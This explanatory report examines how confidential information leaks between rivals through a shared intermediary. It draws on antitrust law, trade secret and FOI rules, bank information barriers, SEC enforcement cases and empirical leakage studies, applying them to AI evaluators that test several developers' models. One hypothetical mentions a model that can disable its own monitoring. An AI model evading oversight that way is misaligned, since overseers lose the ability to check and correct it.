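Competition law protects customers, so a developer whose secret reaches a rival may be suspected of breaking the law as well as harmed by the leak. Companies that know each other's plans can coordinate without meeting. If every developer knows that no other will release a stronger model before the summer, each can delay its own or keep its prices up. The effect is the same if they all confide in one adviser who passes the information on. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the adviser as the hub.

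In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the same subcontractor helped three Latvian companies prepare competing bids to supply food to schools. Without telling the first company, he used its price to set the second bid about 5% lower and the third about 5% below that. The court held that the first company was liable only if it controlled the subcontractor, if it knew of the scheme and meant to contribute to it, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk. A developer that knows its evaluator has no information barrier comes closer to meeting the last condition than one that has checked that a barrier is in place.

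The adviser can be liable too. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand organised meetings for a cartel of chemical companies. It sold no chemicals, but in 2015 the same court upheld fines of €348,000 against it.

In the United States, an enforcer generally has to prove that the rivals had an agreement and, if they only exchanged information, that the exchange harmed competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both sue, and so can injured customers, who can recover three times their losses. European and British authorities can find a violation from a single exchange, and they presume that a company that learns of a rival's plans and stays in the market takes those plans into account. An evaluator's offhand remark that no other developer is close to a certain ability would therefore be unlikely to break American law by itself, but it would be riskier in Europe, especially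 if a developer regularly asked about its rivals.

Exchanging information is safer when it is old, public or combined so that nobody can identify one company's data. American agencies used to treat certain surveys of prices and wages as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies took part and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its conditions would still be hard to meet in a small industry. METR's pilot had only four participants, and three-month-old data about a frontier model may be too old to be useful for safety.

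When rivals need each other's current, detailed data, for instance to plan a merger, they often use a clean team, a small group that sees the confidential data and stays out of decisions where it could be misused. An evaluator could work similarly if it gave each developer only its own results. The risk also depends on the kind of information shared. Two companies could coordinate much more easily if they knew each other's release dates, spare computing capacity or plans to hold back a model, while learning how to fix the same security flaw would help them coordinate very little.

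### Secrets in government hands

A federal official who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime under the Trade Secrets Act, which is separate from the 2016 law on private theft. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must lose her job. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that a company can't sue under the act, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully. The act mainly covers federal officers and employees, so an outside contractor who helps with a test may be bound only by contract.

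Journalists and rivals can also request documents under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company seeking this protection mainly has to show that it keeps the information private, and perhaps also that the government promised to do so. It no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

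Test results are a harder case because the government produces them itself. In 2010 an appeals court refused to apply the business exemption to records that the Federal Reserve had generated about its own loans. A center that measured a model's hacking ability could argue that its results reveal what the developer supplied, and it could invoke other exemptions, such as the one for classified information. Still, the business exemption may not cover everything in the center's files.

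Britain's freedom-of-information law has two comparable exemptions. One covers information received in confidence, if releasing it would let the source sue. The other covers trade secrets and commercial harm, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. No British equivalent of the Trade Secrets Act seems to cover the AI Security Institute. The Official Secrets Act covers subjects such as defence and intelligence, so it would apply to some of the institute's work but not to an ordinary leak of a release date. After such a leak, the developer would have to sue for breach of confidence, and the institute could discipline the employee responsible.

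The EU AI Act deals with confidentiality more directly. Article 78 requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission may demand access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint outside experts who have the right skills and are independent of every AI provider. It is unclear whether an evaluator that accepts free computing credits from developers counts as independent.

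These provisions come closest to a preventive duty, but they have gaps. They cover only what an expert learns while working for the Commission, not what the same expert learned earlier at a developer's invitation. Article 78 sets no penalty of its own for a leak, so a developer would have to rely on the EU's general rules on professional secrecy, national law or a claim for damages. It also does not require different people to examine different companies' models.

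### Is there a duty to prevent misuse?

American brokers must maintain written procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, so a regulator can punish a broker for a weak barrier even if nobody has traded on the information. Evaluators have no such obligation. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) found no universally recognised framework for secure outside assessments of AI, unlike in nuclear energy. They proposed that national authorities certify evaluators. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators but does not regulate how those evaluators store secrets.

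Two rules indirectly push evaluators towards a barrier. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to choose outside evaluators with suitable internal and external security protocols. The code is voluntary, binds developers rather than evaluators, and does not explicitly require the protocols to separate one client's data from another's. In the United States, the SEC can seek a penalty from an employer that knew, or recklessly ignored, that an employee was likely to trade on inside information and did nothing about it. An evaluator whose staff handle Anthropic's unreleased results without any trading policy risks this penalty, but only if someone trades.

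The duty to prevent misuse comes mostly from contracts. Since OpenAI's terms require protective procedures, the company could object to a poor barrier and withdraw access before anything leaked. But it would have no loss to claim for yet, and neither a regulator nor another developer could enforce those terms on its behalf.

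## How are information barriers in banks built and policed?

Unlike AI evaluators, American banks and brokers have a legal duty to prevent the misuse of inside information. They have been building information barriers for decades, and regulators have inspected and punished these firms often enough to leave a detailed record.

A large investment bank needs a barrier because several of its departments earn money from the same companies in conflicting ways. One department advises companies on mergers and helps them raise money. Others trade shares with the bank's own money, carry out customers' trades, and publish research on which shares to buy. Suppose a company, Alder, secretly hires the bank to help it take over Birch, a publicly traded company. A buyer usually has to offer more than the market price, so Birch's shares will probably jump when the news comes out. The bankers may know about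 the deal months in advance, while the bank's traders buy and sell Birch shares every day. A trader who heard about it could profit at the expense of whoever sold him the shares, and his buying might push up the price Alder has to pay.

The bank could avoid the conflict by giving up one of these businesses, but each benefits from the other. Bankers draw on what research analysts know about an industry, and analysts sometimes bring bankers new clients.

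### How a bank keeps a merger secret

When talks with Alder become serious, the bankers give the deal a code name and report it to the control room, the compliance unit that tracks the bank's inside information. The bankers work on the "private side" of the bank, often behind doors that open only to certain key cards, and software may limit the deal's files to approved team members. Traders and salespeople work on the "public side".

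The control room depends on the bankers to report early. Some firms used to wait until the client had signed an engagement letter. In *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990), a review of barriers at 23 firms, SEC staff objected to using the signing as an automatic trigger, because bankers often have inside information well before then.

The control room then puts Birch on the watch list, a confidential list of companies about which the bank has inside information or expects to get it. Most employees can still trade Birch shares, because they could guess from a sudden ban that something was going on. A few small firms in the 1990 review cancelled employees' trades in watch-list shares without giving a reason, and the SEC's staff thought the cancellation was probably a tip. METR's rule against confirming that it lacks access to a model is likewise meant to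 avoid giving hints.

The control room examines trades rather than banning them. Firms in the 1990 review typically checked trades from the previous 5 to 30 business days, then checked each new day's trades the day after. The reviewer needs to know why Birch is on the list to work out what a cheat would do. Morgan Stanley's manual, which the SEC describes in *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2006), told staff to look for purchases of a takeover target's shares and of call options, which gain value when the share price rises. Staff also had to consider the employee's department and how the trade compared with her earlier ones. An employee who suddenly put a large sum into Birch options, having never invested in its industry, would stand out.

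These checks work only if the bank can see its employees' trades, so banks usually require employees to keep their trading accounts at the bank or have statements from outside accounts sent to it. Many employees need permission before each trade, and some have to hold what they buy for a minimum period, which in 1990 ranged from 30 days to a year.

The bankers may need help from an analyst who has followed Birch for years. They could ask her a general question without explaining why, but the SEC's staff found that this often failed, because an analyst who has heard rumours about Birch can guess the reason. The bank then brings her "over the wall". Ideally, the compliance department approves this in advance, and it keeps a written record. The control room then treats her as a member of the deal team and watches her trading more closely. Because she now knows about the deal, the bank may keep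 her away from the public or tell her to answer questions about Birch neutrally.

If she was about to publish a report on Birch, the bank would mislead customers by releasing a recommendation its bankers know to be wrong, but withdrawing the report would give customers a hint of the secret. Most firms in 1990 delayed such reports without explanation, and a large firm could plausibly say that its compliance reviewer was busy. Two firms published reports even when they knew them to be wrong, because stopping them would have meant using the secret.

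The restrictions on a bank's traders need to depend on what they do. A market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell a share at quoted prices, would attract attention by withdrawing, so he usually keeps trading but only accepts trades that customers bring. A desk that bets the bank's own money on takeovers has less reason to keep trading. The SEC's staff thought it prudent to freeze such a desk's trading in a company's securities as soon as the company went on the watch list.

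Shortly before the announcement, the control room moves Birch to the restricted list, which employees can see. The bank then generally stops trading Birch shares for itself, bars employees from trading them and stops suggesting them to customers. It normally cancels any trade that breaks these rules. Some banks also keep a "rumour list" of companies involved in recent or rumoured deals, including deals they did not work on. When they add a company to this list, they search trades from about the previous 30 business days for anything suspicious.

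Banks also check emails and other messages. According to Proskauer, some banks make employees type each email address in full, so that the software can't fill in the wrong one, and warn them before a message leaves the firm. These measures mainly catch mistakes. They won't stop an employee who deliberately passes confidential information to a friend over dinner, and the bank's best chance of catching him is to notice a trade based on that information.

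### What sections 15(g) and 204A require

Congress made these barriers a legal duty in 1988, after several insider-trading scandals. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act says that every registered broker or dealer must "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed" to prevent the firm or its people from misusing material nonpublic information. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act puts the same duty on firms that advise on or manage investments. (Documents from before 2010 call the first provision section 15(f), because Congress later renumbered it.)

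A firm can therefore break the law by having no written policy, by letting a good one lapse or by never enforcing it. But because the policy has to be "reasonably designed", a leak does not automatically put the firm in breach, and a small firm can have simpler arrangements than a large one. The SEC may prescribe particular procedures, but its staff decided in 1990 that fixed rules might be too rigid and left the exchanges and the industry's own regulators to examine firms. Those bodies set minimum standards in 1991, including records of wall crossings, checks on trades and reasonable physical separation.

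The SEC can punish a firm for a weak information barrier without showing that anyone misused a secret. Sacks and Blau (2025), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, give the example of Chanin Capital, which settled a case in 2008 in which the SEC identified no improper trades. Punishing a weak barrier by itself makes sense because misuse is hard to prove. A trader can nearly always give another reason for buying a share, and a firm that doesn't record who opened a file can't show who knew what was in it. Requiring proof of misuse every time would therefore give the most protection to the firms with the worst records.

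A good barrier can also help protect a bank from liability. Normally, a court might treat a bank as knowing everything its employees know, so its traders could break the law by buying Birch shares even if they knew nothing about the deal. In 1983, the SEC's chairman told Congress that a firm with an effective barrier would not be liable for such trades. A firm with a poor barrier can face a penalty for an employee's insider trading if its failure to keep up its procedures contributed substantially to the offence.

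Section 15(g) covers only misuse that breaks securities law. A banker who told one client about another's unannounced product would probably breach a contract, but the section would hardly apply unless someone might trade on the information. Sacks and Blau say that banks increasingly protect all confidential information, partly because carelessness can break privacy rules and annoy customers. A similar law for AI evaluators would need broader wording, because a developer may worry more about a rival learning its training methods than about anyone trading on its test results.

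### What examiners found at 19 brokers

In September 2012, the SEC published its staff's findings from examinations of information barriers at 19 brokers (SEC, 2012). The SEC examined six of the largest, and the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, examined the other 13. The examiners also checked whether each barrier had kept up with new business and technology. Shearman (2012) called the report the SEC's first comprehensive statement on the subject in more than two decades. The report has no legal force, but Shearman expected examiners to treat it as a standard.

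The examiners were concerned about the amount of informal contact between people with inside information and people who traded or sold shares. Nobody recorded these conversations, so firms could hardly trace a leak. Firms considered them too numerous to document and relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves.

Some firms also placed senior executives "above the wall". These executives received inside information from one department while managing another that could profit from it, often with no record of what they had learned and no restrictions on what they did next. A firm needs someone who can see the whole business, but an executive who knows about the Birch deal and also supervises the traders can influence them without mentioning it, for instance by approving a larger position than usual. The executive might not realise that the deal is why the position seems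 attractive. The same could happen at an AI evaluator whose research director oversees tests for two rival developers.

Many other gaps concerned records and timing. Pinedo reports in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* that deal teams sometimes told the control room about a deal late, and that some firms put a company on a list only after the client had formally hired them. The SEC's staff had criticised a similar delay in 1990. No broker told the examiners it could detect confidentiality agreements that employees made orally or by email without informing the control room. Some firms kept no record of deals they had judged too unimportant for the list, so nobody could check those judgments later. Others brought traders over the wall but did not specifically review their trades afterwards.

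Proskauer's summary also lists some simpler failures. Some private-side offices had glass walls, so people could read confidential material through them. IT and operations staff who supported the bankers sometimes sat outside the barrier. Some firms left compliance and IT staff out of their email checks, although both groups can see a lot of confidential information, and some did not monitor chat rooms. Firms also lacked a systematic check on employees who moved from the private side to the public side and took their knowledge with them.

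The examiners praised firms that recorded which employees had opened confidential files and regularly checked who still had access to sensitive rooms and networks. They also approved of systems that notified the control room automatically, since these do not depend on bankers remembering to call. Some brokers had extended their checks to credit default swaps and other instruments whose value depends on a company's fortunes, because a careful insider trader would avoid its ordinary shares. Others looked for suspicious patterns, such as a newly opened account or one that traded in several companies on the watch list. Some reversed every trade an employee made without asking permission, even if they would have approved it, and the examiners thought this might be an effective deterrent.

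The examiners assessed controls, so their findings do not show how often secrets crossed the barriers. Economists have tried to answer that question from trading data. The SEC's announcement also mostly refers to "some" firms without giving numbers. But the examiners found gaps in oversight at most of the firms, even though all of them had been under a legal duty for more than twenty years. An AI evaluator that has never had an outside inspection probably has gaps too.

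### Virtu's shared password

Virtu Americas carried out share trades for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. After it completed a customer's order, its database recorded the customer's name, the share, the price, the quantity and whether the customer had bought or sold. In a September 2023 complaint, the SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates, including the traders, could open this database with either of two generic usernames and passwords, which many employees knew and shared.

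The completed trades in the database could still be useful because large funds often spread a purchase over several days to avoid driving up the price. A Virtu trader who saw a fund buying a stock all day on Monday could guess that it would continue on Tuesday, then buy some before the fund did and sell at a higher price.

According to the SEC, Virtu told customers that it had information barriers, and told some of them that only employees who needed their data could see it. Some customers had asked how the firm handled their information, but they had no way to check the answer. A developer that sends an evaluator a security questionnaire is in the same position unless it can also test the controls or have an auditor do so.

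According to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), Virtu noticed weaknesses in August 2018, but the SEC alleged that it did not fix them until April 2019. Virtu rejected the charges and called them politically motivated, Investment Executive's *SEC alleges Virtu failed to guard client data* reports. Virtu said, according to KELO-FM, that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database, and that it had voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019. If so, the problem had about as ordinary a cause as METR's misplaced data.

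The SEC never found that anyone at Virtu had traded improperly. At a hearing in August 2024, Virtu's lawyer said that the SEC still had no proof after three years and 30,000 documents (Lee, 2024, *As SEC Sues Virtu For Allowing Access to MNPI Motions to Dismiss*). The SEC's lawyer replied that Virtu might not know whether, or how often, anyone had exploited the flaw. This is plausible, because when many people share a username, a log can't easily show which of them looked at a file.

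The judge let the whole case go forward. Lawyers on both sides agreed that no earlier case on section 15(g) was directly applicable, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The two sides then settled before a trial could clarify the law. On 2 December 2025, the court ordered Virtu Americas to pay $2.5 million and permanently prohibited it from violating section 15(g), as the SEC announced in *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). Virtu did not admit or deny the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including those about misleading customers, so the penalty covered only the allegedly weak barrier.

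### McKinsey's partners on both sides

The problem at MIO Partners, an investment firm owned by the consultancy McKinsey, was overlapping roles, not passwords. MIO invests only for current and former McKinsey partners and employees. It had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that McKinsey was advising, and some of the McKinsey partners who oversaw its investments also had access to those companies' confidential information through their consulting work. The SEC said in *McKinsey Affiliate to Pay $18 Million for Compliance Failures* (2021) that these partners routinely learned of financial results, planned bankruptcies and mergers before the public did.

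Information could also have been misused in the other direction. In one case, a partner could see that MIO had invested in a bankrupt company through an outside fund manager, while a McKinsey unit could influence that company's reorganisation plan. The SEC saw a risk that the unit would favour a plan that benefited MIO, and therefore McKinsey's own people.

MIO paid $18 million in November 2021 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC objected that MIO lacked adequate procedures for people who both consulted for clients and oversaw investments. A&O Shearman's *Consulting Firm Settles Allegations That It Had Inadequate Procedures* (2021) notes that the SEC did not allege that MIO had ever traded on inside information. Separate floors and locked files would not have helped, because the same partners did the consulting and attended the investment meetings. MIO could have chosen investment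 overseers who did no consulting. A small AI evaluator would find this harder if only the same few specialists could run or supervise its tests.

### Other penalties and whether they deter

Morgan Stanley had a control room, a watch list and a manual, but for years it failed to check much of its employees' trading. After it merged with Dean Witter in 1997, the control room used two reports to follow trades in employees' and their relatives' accounts. In about 2000, it stopped reading one of them, apparently believing that the other contained everything. As a result, it did not check about 251,000 accounts until 2004. Coding errors hid another 183,000. More than a third of all these accounts were inactive. Staff also had to enter each watch-list company's securities into two separate computer systems. They often failed to enter them correctly in the second, so the daily checks missed some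 or all of the securities of about 3,000 companies.

Morgan Stanley's control room told the SEC that it knew of no insider trading since the merger, but this was weak evidence because it had not checked many of the trades. The failures were discovered only after the SEC began investigating. The SEC (2006) announced that Morgan Stanley had agreed to pay $10 million, hire an independent consultant and review four years of unchecked trades.

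The SEC had brought at least five cases over weak barriers between 1994 and 2003, including one against Goldman Sachs in 2003. Several more followed the Morgan Stanley case:

- 2009, Merrill Lynch, $7 million. Merrill used an intercom, the "squawk box", to tell its staff about large customer orders so that they could find someone to take the other side. Some brokers left a telephone beside it all day so that outside day traders could listen, in return for commissions and cash. *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2009) describes one order from September 2003. Within about two minutes of the announcement, at least 15 day traders bought 52,400 shares. They and others sold while Merrill was still buying for its customer, and made $7,798 in under an hour. Merrill had told its brokers to keep orders confidential, but it did not know who had a squawk box. The SEC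 (2009) announced the penalty.
- 2011, Merrill Lynch, $10 million. Between 2003 and 2005, some brokers told the firm's own traders about customers' orders, and the traders copied them. One trader wrote that he liked "to do what the smart guys are doing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch to pay $10 million to settle SEC case* (2011). The penalty also covered undisclosed fees and poor records, as SEC Actions' *Merrill Settles SEC Claims* explains.
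- 2024, Morgan Stanley, over $249 million. The SEC accused the bank and the former head of one of its desks of fraud for disclosing customers' plans to sell large blocks of shares. It also charged the bank with failing to enforce its policies on inside information. TipRanks' *Morgan Stanley to pay more than $249M to settle SEC fraud charges* breaks the sum down into about $138 million in gains, $28 million in interest and a penalty of $83 million.

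These penalties bore little relation to the harm the SEC could show. MIO paid $18 million although the SEC alleged no improper trade, while Merrill paid $7 million after its brokers sold access to customers' orders. The firms' size and wealth probably explain some of the difference, as do changes in the SEC's leadership and the bargaining behind every settlement. A firm deciding how much to spend on its barrier could not have predicted its penalty from this record.

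Most of the penalties look too small to deter a large bank by themselves. Morgan Stanley's $10 million penalty in 2006 came to less than $200 for each of its more than 53,000 employees. Virtu paid about $167,000 for each month its data was unprotected. If proper controls would have cost more than that, Virtu saved money despite being caught, at least before legal fees.

The block-trading case cost the bank much more, but even there the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the bank gained only the $138 million it had to give up, and would pay $249 million if the SEC caught it and nothing otherwise. A bank that cared only about this money would profit on average if it expected to get caught less than about 55% of the time (138 ÷ 249), which is a high detection rate for misconduct that leaves so few traces.

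A bank's second penalty doesn't necessarily show that the first failed to deter. Merrill's two penalties came two years apart, but the misuse of customers' orders in the second case had ended before the SEC imposed the first penalty. Morgan Stanley's block trading did come well after its 2006 penalty, but that is one failure at a very large bank, and nobody knows how many others the penalty prevented.

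Besides paying a penalty, Merrill had to audit its new procedures at least every two years for six years and send the SEC the results. Virtu's shareholders sued over what it had told them about its barriers, and in March 2025 a judge let part of their case continue, according to a notice on Newsfile. Employees can lose their careers or go to prison for insider trading, which probably frightens them more than a fine their employer pays.

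A $2.5 million penalty would hurt a small AI evaluator far more than it hurt Virtu, and an evaluator already risks losing its clients, so it doesn't need larger fines than a bank to make it careful. But someone needs the power to inspect its internal controls, because a firm may not notice when they fail. Morgan Stanley did not notice for years that its control room had stopped checking hundreds of thousands of accounts.

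## Do information barriers in banks stop information from flowing?

When confidential information leaks across a bank's barrier, the bank's trading records can show signs of it. Economists have searched these records for such signs, with conflicting results. In the most detailed study, from Germany, banks traded as if information had crossed their barriers. A newer study of currency trading found no sign of leaks across the barriers it examined.

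### How trades can reveal a leak

Suppose Birch tells its bank's loan officers that it will soon cut its profit forecast, and the bank's traders sell Birch shares a week before the announcement. The traders may have heard the news from a loan officer, or they may have been lucky. But over thousands of announcements, traders without inside information should trade in the right direction about half the time. If a bank's traders do much better with companies that borrow from the bank than with other companies, luck is not a plausible explanation.

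Expertise is harder to rule out. A bank that lends to many chemical companies probably employs people who understand the industry, and its traders might predict those companies' profits from public information. Researchers therefore look for cases where expertise and a leak would have different effects. Expertise should help most with news that comes on a known date, such as quarterly earnings, because analysts can prepare for it. An unscheduled profit warning is harder to foresee without inside information. Expertise should also outlast a loan, whereas a company stops sending a bank confidential reports once it has repaid the loan.

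This method finds a pattern across many trades and can't identify the employee who leaked the information. It also misses secrets that nobody trades on, which probably include most of the technical secrets an AI evaluator holds.

### What German banks did before news about their borrowers

German banks may lend to a company and also trade its shares for their own profit. The United States forbids this for banks with insured deposits. Under EU law, a bank may trade a borrower's shares even while its loan officers have inside information, as long as an effective barrier keeps that information from its traders.

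*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) tests whether the barriers worked by combining two confidential databases that German authorities had never linked for supervision. One contains every trade by institutions with a German banking licence, and the other contains their larger loans. The study follows 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017. Its sample covers about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, mergers and changes of management.

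They called a bank a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. For each event, they calculated each bank's net purchases of the company's shares over the previous two weeks. They compared relationship banks with other banks before the same event, and each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry. The second comparison removes any advantage that comes from knowing an industry well.

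The results are clearest for unscheduled news about earnings and dividends that moved a share price by more than 2% relative to the market. Buying before good news and selling afterwards, or the reverse for bad news, takes two correct decisions, so a trader choosing at random would succeed 25% of the time. Banks without a lending relationship with the company succeeded 25.8% of the time, and a lending relationship raised that rate by 6.2 percentage points. Lending banks had no significant advantage before unscheduled news that barely moved the price. Their advantage was also much larger before unscheduled news that did move the price than before scheduled earnings reports that moved prices by as much. If expertise explained the advantage, the opposite would be expected.

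Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank's trades in the same company over time. They found unusually large purchases before good news while the bank was a major lender to the company, but no significant effect in other periods, including after the lending relationship had ended. The effect was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan as in other quarters. German law requires a bank to obtain financial information before it lends, so this is when its loan officers are likely to have learned something new.

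Another test used events that involved two companies. Suppose Birch plans to take over Cedar, and the bank lends to Birch but not to Cedar. Around such events, the bank's chance of making a well-timed pair of trades in Cedar's shares was about 20 percentage points higher. Around Cedar's other news, it had no significant advantage. A trader who was just good at valuing Cedar should have done well around both kinds of news, so the contrast is hard to explain without a leak from the lending side. There were relatively few of these two-company events, so the exact figure is less reliable than the main results.

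Banks made moderate profits from the information. They earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading the shares of each company with which they had a lending relationship. Relationship banks had 11 such borrowers on average, which makes about €4.4 million per bank per quarter. When banks had no lending relationship with a company, they made no profit on average from trading its shares. The economist James Barth, quoted in ProMarket, suggests that supervisors may worry less about such modest gains. But the people who sold Birch's shares too cheaply still lost money, and Birch had given its bank the information to get a loan.

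A 2013 German law required banks with very large trading operations to move their own-account trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016. The paper found similar evidence of informed trading before and after the law, although the law had many exceptions and left risk management centralised. This suggests that a separate legal entity does little to stop information from flowing if the same people can still see both sides.

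### Did the banks try to hide it?

The way the banks traded suggests that at least some people acted deliberately, though some leaks could be accidental. Relationship banks tended to build their well-timed positions through many small trades. They were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely than other banks to use an above-median number of trades, even after adjusting for the size of the position. A given bank also changed how it traded a company's shares when its lending relationship with that company began or ended.

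The banks showed no advantage before news that moved a price by more than 10%. Nearly all the insider-trading prosecutions that Germany's financial regulator disclosed in its annual reports for those years involved price movements that large. Haselmann and colleagues think banks avoided the events most likely to attract an investigation.

Both findings have other possible explanations. Small trades move the price less, so a trader with a secret has reason to split his orders even if no regulator is watching. The largest shocks may have surprised the companies themselves, leaving them nothing to tell their banks. The small trades still suggest that the traders knew they had valuable information, whether they were hiding it from regulators or from other traders.

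People who traded with these banks every day also seem to have distrusted their information barriers and set prices accordingly. On an exchange, a buyer doesn't know who is selling, but in a private trade each side knows the other. When banks privately traded shares in companies they had lent to, they got worse prices than other banks, compared with how both did on an exchange. The difference was about 22% of the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, measured on trades typically only 12 seconds apart.

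### How a risk manager can give away a secret

A loan officer may have told a trader. But information can also cross a barrier without anyone mentioning it, because banking rules require a central risk department that can see both the loans and the trades, so that it can notice when the bank has too much at stake in one company.

Suppose the bank's traders have bet that Birch's shares will fall, and its loan officers learn that Birch is about to announce good news. A risk manager who knows about both can't tell the traders the news. But he may lower the limit on how much they can stake on Birch, or ask them to justify their position. A trader who unexpectedly faces either can guess that good news is coming and close his bet before the announcement, even though the risk manager never told him the news.

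The German trades partly fit this explanation. Banks that had bet against a borrower bought its shares heavily before good unscheduled news. Before bad news, banks mostly sold shares they already owned and did not open new bets against the borrower, as one would expect if somebody was trying to limit the bank's losses. But some banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought more before good news, which a risk manager would have little reason to encourage. Direct conversations could explain all of these trades. Haselmann and colleagues had no data on trading limits and say their results don't prove that risk managers were responsible.

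Even so, the example shows why telling a supervisor to keep quiet isn't enough. If an AI evaluator's research director learns that one developer's model can disable its own monitoring, and then asks the team testing another model to spend an extra week on monitoring, the team learns something from the request. To avoid this, the director would have to act as if she didn't know, which could make the second test worse.

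### Other studies of leaks inside banks

Besides informing share trades, a loan officer's information could improve the profit forecasts that a bank's research analysts publish. Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, compared these analysts' forecasts for a borrower before and after their bank made the loan. The comparison groups were the same analysts' forecasts for companies that had not borrowed and other analysts' forecasts for the same borrower. After the loan, the errors of the bank's own analysts fell by about 17% of the average error.

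The improvement occurred only when the analyst's bank had arranged the loan, not when it had merely contributed money to a loan another bank arranged. The arranging bank typically deals most closely with the borrower. The improvement was also greater for small companies, companies with bad news, and loans that set financial conditions the borrower had to meet. An analyst's general skill can't easily explain these differences, though a loan might prompt the bank's analysts to study a company more carefully.

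Mergers offer another test. According to Thomas Jefferson University's *Do Big Banks Skirt M&A Laws?*, finance professor Tim Mooney examined 3,846 mergers whose advisers included banks that also ran mutual funds. The funds bought shares in about 22% of the targets their own bank was advising, but only 2% of other targets. They were also more likely to sell before a target announced it was pulling out of a merger.

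The gap between 22% and 2% probably overstates the leakage. As Mooney says, it is hard to show why a bank's funds bought shares in the companies it advised. A company might hire a bank that already follows it closely, and the bank's funds might like its shares for the same reasons. The funds' share sales before a merger collapsed are harder to explain this way, because a fund manager who merely liked a company would have had no reason to sell just then.

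Not every study found a leak. According to Haselmann and colleagues, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) examined how investment banks that advised companies, and those banks' clients, traded around the companies' takeovers and earnings announcements, and found little evidence that either group had traded on the banks' secrets. Griffin and colleagues had data on individual trades and argued that their results cast doubt on earlier studies, which mostly used investors' quarterly reports of their shareholdings. A quarterly report can show that a fund bought a company's shares between January and March, but if the company announced a takeover in February, it can't show whether the fund bought before or after the news. Mooney used public records, so this objection may apply to his results as well.

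It doesn't apply to the German study, which had the time of every trade. Griffin and his colleagues studied clients' trades and the banks' market making, whereas the German study included trades that banks made for their own profit. It also looked at lenders, which receive confidential information for years and not just during one deal. Both studies could therefore be right about the barriers they examined.

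### Currency traders behind a barrier

The best evidence that a barrier can work comes from the market for the Israeli shekel. Large banking groups own both dealers, which trade currencies with customers, and investment funds. A barrier separates each dealer from the funds in its group, but the funds have no such barrier between them. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) therefore compares what happened with and without a barrier in the same market, and often inside the same group.

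They used records of about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024, which cover nearly the whole market. They picked out days when a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, because traders tend to trade more when they have more valuable information. If the dealer told a fund in its group what it knew, the fund would probably trade more than usual that day. They compared the fund's total trading with that of funds that see the same public news but have no connection to the dealer. They also checked that trading by the two kinds of fund had moved in parallel on the days before.

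To check that the test would have detected a leak, the researchers repeated it on client funds that regularly trade with the dealer, because earlier research had shown that dealers share information with such clients. They left out any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or soon afterwards, so that the large trade itself could not account for the client's activity. They also ran the test in the other direction, from funds to dealers, and between sister funds in the same group. The table gives each change as a number of standard deviations of a firm's daily trading, where one standard deviation is roughly the size of a normal daily fluctuation.

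| Who made the large trade | Who might have learned something | Internal barrier between them? | Change in the second firm's trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Fund in the same group | Yes | None detected; a rise above 0.53 is unlikely |
| Dealer | Client fund | No | +0.76 |
| Fund | Dealer in the same group | Yes | None detected; a rise above 0.082 is unlikely |
| Fund | Its regular dealer | No | +0.18 |
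| Fund | Sister fund that uses different dealers | No | +1.80 |
| Fund | Sister fund that uses the same dealers | No | +3.15 |

The barriers seem to have held in crises and in calmer times, for large and small firms, and for hedge funds and other funds. The result also holds when all days in the period are counted, not just those with large trades. The daily trading of dealers and funds in the same group was no more closely related than that of dealers and funds in different groups.

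However, this version of the paper leaves room for some leakage. It rules out only a rise above 0.53 standard deviations among the walled-off funds, and 0.53 is about 70% of the clients' average reaction. The contrast is sharper in a 2025 version, which uses 21 million trades. Trading by walled-off funds changed by −0.02 standard deviations, while trading by clients rose by 1.9 and trading by sister funds by 1.7. The estimate for clients more than doubled between the two versions, so its size probably depends a lot on choices made in the analysis, but both versions support the same conclusion. The Wharton School lists a newer version with 23 million trades.

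A leak may also not show up in trading volume. A fund that receives useful information might cancel a purchase, or sell shekels instead of buying the same amount, without trading more than usual. It might trade another currency, which the data don't cover. A fund that wanted to avoid suspicion would be most careful on the days the study examined. The German banks showed no advantage before the most conspicuous news, so a study limited to that news would have found no evidence against them.

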